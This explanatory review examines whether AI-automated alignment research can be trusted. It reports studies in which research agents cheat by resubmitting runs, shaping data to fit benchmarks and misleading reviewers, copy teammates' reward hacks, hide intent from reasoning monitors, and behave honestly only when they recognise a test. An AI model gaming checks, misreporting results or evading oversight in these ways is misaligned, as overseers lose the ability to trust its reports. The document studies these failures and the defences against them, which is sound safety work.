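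Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a monitor read the traces of all 1,601 attempts, and it found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble the benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, which approved each proposal, about what the method would do. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

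The monitor caught eight attempts to mislead the reviewer in 1,601, which is a low rate, though it may have missed others. It ran on the same model as the agents, so the two may share blind spots. But it could read the agents' written reasoning, where plans to cheat tended to appear, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

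### Cheating can spread through shared work

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave about 20,000 agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

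Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Telling agents what counts as success also had a large effect. Among agents that saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions stated that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that statement.

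Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning, and two after a second warning. But when the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The rates may not apply to research papers, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

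The finding still matters to laboratories whose research agents share their work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents read one another's results and code on a forum. In a single trial without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the safety gap, down from 23.3%, so isolating agents probably makes them less effective. Vaid's results suggest a precaution that would hinder agents less, which is to remove rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it.

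### Should a check become a training reward?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose training agents with a reward signal based on fabrication rates from FabScore, their tool for comparing papers with code. They hope this would discourage fabrication and encourage agents to implement the methods they describe.

The best argument for using the checks in training is that the alternatives may be worse. If developers reward convincing papers and never look at the code, an invented result can be rewarded as much as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* finds that a model's tendency to invent legal and medical citations varies with its stage of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The study shows how a score based on surface features can favour the version that invents more, but it can't show which reward caused the behaviour. FabScore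 checks more than surface features and raises few false alarms, so a penalty based on it would usually fall on a real fault.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a training reward with similar access to evidence. A judge sees the agent's files and full trace and can rerun its code. The agent never sees the judge's scoring criteria during training, which is meant to encourage it to produce a good replication rather than aim at particular criteria.

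The main argument against training on FabScore is that it misses many fabrications and leaves more than a quarter of claims unsettled. Developers would have to decide how to score the unsettled claims. If these are not penalised, training may favour papers that nobody can check. If they count as fabrications, training will penalise honest work, since most of the numbers that the checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not certify were traceable. Running FabScore with Codex would catch more fabrications but also penalise more sound claims.

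A reward based on the check is also the same whether a model corrects an error or reshapes it to pass. Training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn, and correcting a false claim may require running a difficult experiment properly. Vaid summarises research by Baker and colleagues on a monitor that read a model's reasoning during coding tasks. After the researchers added the monitor to the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found concealment even when the penalty depended only on a model's final actions. If integrity checks had the same effect, a low fabrication rate after training could mean either better research or better-hidden faults, and FabScore alone could not tell which.

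*Scientist World* (2026) builds its reward data from 1,500 research ideas scored only on measured results, such as performance on test data kept out of training, and never by a language model. The team also removed invented run results from the worked training examples. Scoring this way keeps a model from earning reward by appealing to a language model judge, but it requires a measurement that people trust, which much of alignment research lacks.

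FabScore would probably be a better training signal than a reviewer's opinion of the text. But developers who trained with it would need a different check, kept out of training, to find out whether the training had worked.

### Defences

Records that an agent can't edit make some errors harder to reshape. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results. The system attached that description unchanged to the results, so the agent could not rewrite its account of the method to suit the outcome. One monitor checked the code against the rules, and another compared it with the description. Any edit to the code needed fresh approval. If safeguards like these cut the share of reshaped errors in the small model from three in ten to one in 20, the share of wrong claims would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The 20 errors that the check could never detect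 would remain.

Having another party recompute the results can expose some of those. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator instead of scoring it themselves, so a mistake in an agent's scoring code could not affect the official result. Outsiders often lack the files they need to recompute results. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of the AI research systems it covers release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces. Without the seeds and traces, an outsider may be able to run the program but can't confirm that a particular run produced the published number.

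Withholding a check from an AI agent shows whether an improvement it makes is real. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write difficult tests for other AI models. The agent could see two models' scores, so it might have written tests that were hard only for those two. The researchers therefore also tested a third model and never showed the agent its results. On a test the agent designed without human direction, one of the first two models scored 90 out of 100 and the third scored 80. On a test built with detailed human direction, their scores were 43.5 and 39.1. Both scores fell by about half, so the extra difficulty was not specific to the models whose scores the agent could see.

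A hidden check loses some of its value once people use it to make choices. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. Their final test then used simulated conversations that had played no part in that choice. A laboratory that rejects papers for failing a hidden check and asks for new ones is also selecting on that check, even if no agent ever sees the result.

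Nguyen and Bagci recommend recalculating numbers at every edit and occasionally running a strong audit to check what the numbers mean. If a laboratory chooses claims for the audit at random, it can also estimate how many errors get past the routine checks in claims that nobody flagged. The auditor has to look for faults that the routine checks can't detect, for example by reading the code or running a new experiment. People should probably do much of this work for now, since Li and colleagues found that current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks.

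The sample has to be fairly large. In the small model, an audit of 60 random claims would find about one error if the agent had corrected everything the check flagged, and three if it had reshaped three in ten of those instead. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. With 400 claims the expected counts are eight and 20, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The claims should come from many papers, because fabricated claims tend to cluster. At an hour per claim, the larger audit would take one person about ten weeks, so it is better suited to monitoring a laboratory's whole output than to judging a single paper.

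## How far should a pass or a flag change belief in a safety claim?

A flag is a reason to look at the files, but it is rarely enough evidence to accuse anyone. A pass makes it more likely that a paper's numbers are right. It gives much less support to a conclusion such as "this model is safe to release", because correct numbers can come from a test that measures the wrong thing.

### What one flag or one pass is worth

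Suppose 4% of the numbers in a laboratory's papers are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong numbers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 numbers, 40 are wrong. The check flags 32 of those, along with 48 of the 960 right ones, so 32 of the 80 flagged numbers (40%) are wrong. Of the 920 numbers that pass, eight (0.9%) are wrong.

An error is ten times as likely after a flag as before it, but the flagged number is still probably right. A paper with 30 correct numbers has a 79% chance of drawing at least one flag. Many wrong numbers are honest mistakes, as in human research. If authors had invented one in ten of the wrong numbers, and the check caught inventions and mistakes equally often, only 4% of the flagged numbers would be inventions, too few to justify alleging fabrication from a flag alone.

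A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is also equally accurate, a number that both checks flag will be wrong 91% of the time. But if both checks flag a number because they misread the same table, the second flag adds no evidence.

A safety claim usually rests on many numbers. If it rests on 30 and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 71% without the check and still about 23% when all 30 have passed. The check is therefore well worth running. These figures depend heavily on the base rate of errors.

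| Numbers wrong before the check | Flagged numbers that are wrong | Passed numbers that are wrong | Chance that at least one of 30 passed numbers is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 4% | 40% | 0.9% | 23% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 79% |

In the FabScore survey of AI-written papers, the share of fabricated claims ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% depending on the source, so no single row applies to all such research. A laboratory can estimate its own base rate by tracing a random sample of numbers by hand. It also has to keep measuring the check's recall, because recall falls when agents revise their papers until they pass.

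Errors are rarely independent, since many numbers may come from one faulty dataset. In the extreme case, where all 30 numbers are right or wrong together and get the same verdict, the chance that at least one passed number is wrong is 0.9%, compared with 23% if errors are independent, but if one is wrong, all 30 are. This correlation is better for a claim that needs every number to be right, but worse for one that relies on several experiments to back one another up, as safety assessments usually do.

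### Correct numbers and a false conclusion

In another invented case, a research agent gives a company's next model 300 prompts that tempt it to deceive its user. The model recognises 240 of them as tests and answers those honestly. It takes the other 60 for ordinary requests and deceives the user on 15. The agent reports 15 deceptive answers out of 300, or 5%. The company releases the model because this is below its 10% limit.

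Every number in the paper is correct. A rate of 5.0% is possible for 300 prompts, it matches the results file, and the agent ran no other analyses. A rerun or fresh prompts in the same style would give about the same figure. But customers aren't running tests, so in everyday use the model would deceive them closer to 25% of the time.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, use the same rates in a worked example and ask which safety claims still hold. The claim that the model *can* deceive users holds, because it did so in the test. The claim that it deceives them 5% of the time does not apply to everyday use, and the claim that the rate in everyday use is below 10% is false.

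They also prove that an average score can't reveal the problem. One model might be honest in every test and never outside tests, while another is honest half the time everywhere. On an even mix of test-like and ordinary prompts, both score 50%. Telling them apart requires comparing each model's scores on the two kinds of prompt.

A model's suspicions can also make a result look too bad. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave more when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. Most models in that study considered, in most runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. A deception rate such as the 41.6% in the earlier example could therefore be too high or too low, even if the agent counted correctly.

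Developers already face this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra often recognised that it was being tested. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. That objection would hold even if every reported rate were accurate. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

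In the invented case, a checker who could read the model's reasoning might separate the prompts the model recognised as tests from the other 60 and discover the 25% rate. That works only if the model writes down its suspicions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity they could inspect. In every model, a simple measurement of that activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show one. The test prompts differed from the ordinary ones in style and subject, so the measurement may partly have picked up those differences.

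More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some suspicion on the model's part may be unavoidable. Many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model would have good reason to suspect that such a task is a test.

### Why careful review may not be enough

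Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors like this could survive extensive review even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. People often misjudge what stand-ins such as honesty tests imply about a model's behaviour in use, and scientists in other fields have made similar mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea because later experiments contradicted it. In alignment, the release of a dangerous model could be what exposes an over-optimistic assessment.

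Training may also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because rewarding agents for work that human reviewers approve of leaves mainly the mistakes those reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers won't think to look for. Reviewers can also miss problems when they have full records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people given complete records of safety experiments were more suspicious of a deliberately flawed experiment than an honest one only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

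The last step in the argument is about how people combine results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that share an assumption and each offer evidence that the next model is not scheming. Some invented figures show how much the shared assumption can matter.

Suppose the company starts with a 20% estimate that the model is scheming, and ten papers each report one test of it. A harmless model always passes, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the company's estimate from 20% to about 0.02%.

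Now suppose all ten tests work only if the model can't tell it is being tested. There is a 10% chance it can, in which case a scheming model would pass every time. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times what the company would estimate if it treated the tests as independent. Another 90 papers of the same kind would lower it only to 2.4%. Checking the numbers in all 100 papers wouldn't lower it further, because the example already assumes they are correct.

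Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique. Others may stay hidden until circumstances change. A commenter on the LessWrong summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how closely loan losses were linked using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model seemed sound by the standards of the time, but they all failed together when prices fell.

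AI reviewers can share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small open models judge which of two answers was better. Each model judged with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

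These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every accurate judge look wrong at once, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

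Adding weaker models made the panel more varied but not always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

### Does the argument apply only to AI?

Much of the case against automating alignment research also applies to human research. Human alignment researchers rely on the same kinds of honesty test, and a model can recognise a test whether a human or an AI wrote it. People also misjudge evidence, share assumptions with their colleagues and learn to write papers that reviewers like. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has such errors, so their case against automation depends on AI making the errors harder to find.

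The strongest evidence for that is the volume of work, since agents already produce more than people can inspect. Whether AI systems share more errors than people do is less clear. Hossain and colleagues did not test human judges, who might also share mistakes if they had trained in the same field. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' older models. But a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so human forecasters' errors would be correlated too.

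A defender of automated research can also reply that readers already discount AI-written work. Another commenter on the LessWrong summary expects millions of AI papers to shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main problem would then be wasted effort, with less risk of false confidence. This is a good reply if readers discount the whole body of research at once, but not if they discount each paper separately. In the ten-paper example, a cautious reader might assume that a scheming model passes each test two times in three instead of one in two. If the reader still treated the tests as independent, the estimated chance of scheming would fall to 0.4% after ten papers and to almost zero after 100.

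In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks people should be able to evaluate much experimental alignment work because it looks like normal science, which they have a fairly good record of evaluating. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replies that some of these experiments probably don't measure what the researchers think they do. Both can be right, since reviewers may be good at spotting a missing control group and still overlook a test that the model can recognise.

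A commenter who works on testing physical AI systems thinks the problem is narrower than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many of them their tests cover, which makes part of a vague judgement checkable. The commenter concedes that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine related evidence. It also doesn't solve the hardest case, in which a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

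Feedback from real incidents may be the defender's best evidence. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Developers can therefore learn from failures short of catastrophe and correct an assessment that was too optimistic.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. They doubt this will last, and OpenAI already reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. How much to worry therefore depends largely on whether future models' failures remain visible and survivable.

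### Adversarial replication and its cost

Some proposals aim to test the assumptions behind a result as well as its numbers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code of practice with stricter requirements for higher-stakes claims. Exploratory work would mainly need labelled conjectures and a list of unknowns. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure would need an independent replication or an adversarial one, in which another team tries to break the result. Claims used to justify a release would have to meet the whole code.

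An adversarial team could have exposed the problem in the 300-prompt test by replacing the prompts with real customer requests and checking whether the deception rate rose. A friendly rerun would have confirmed the 5% rate. In the ten-paper example, if adversarial testing cut the doubt about the shared assumption from 10% to 2%, the chance of scheming would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%, whereas the extra 90 papers barely lowered it.

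The replicating team has to differ from the original in ways that matter. If it uses the same model to design the new test, it may repeat the original mistake. A laboratory could record which papers depend on the same dataset, measurement or assumption, so that a fault in one paper prompts a review of the others.

Replication by outsiders seems to be rare in alignment research. In a pilot survey of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. One person coded all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with outside verification could be as high as 28%.

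Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for adversarial verification. If a replication costs as much as the original study, that would pay to repeat between one in 19 and one in nine studies. Navaie would choose some claims to verify by lottery, so that a laboratory can't avoid verification by presenting its strongest claims as less important.

A replication lottery is better at deterring habitual carelessness than at catching a single bad result. If it selects 10% of claims at random, a laboratory with 20 unsound claims has only a 12% chance that none of them is selected. For a laboratory with one unsound claim, that chance is 90%, which is too high if the release of a dangerous model depends on the claim, so claims of that kind always need replication.

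Replicators may also need access to unreleased models and to prompts that could help people misuse the models. Navaie proposes that laboratories share this material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms, and publish a record of what they have withheld and why. Setting up this access takes time, and the replication itself can delay a release.

If only one laboratory takes on the costs of following Navaie's code, it puts itself at a disadvantage against its rivals. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to impose the code's requirements on everyone. No one yet knows whether the code would make research more reliable. Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory applies it to one group of projects and compares their results with those of a group under existing rules.
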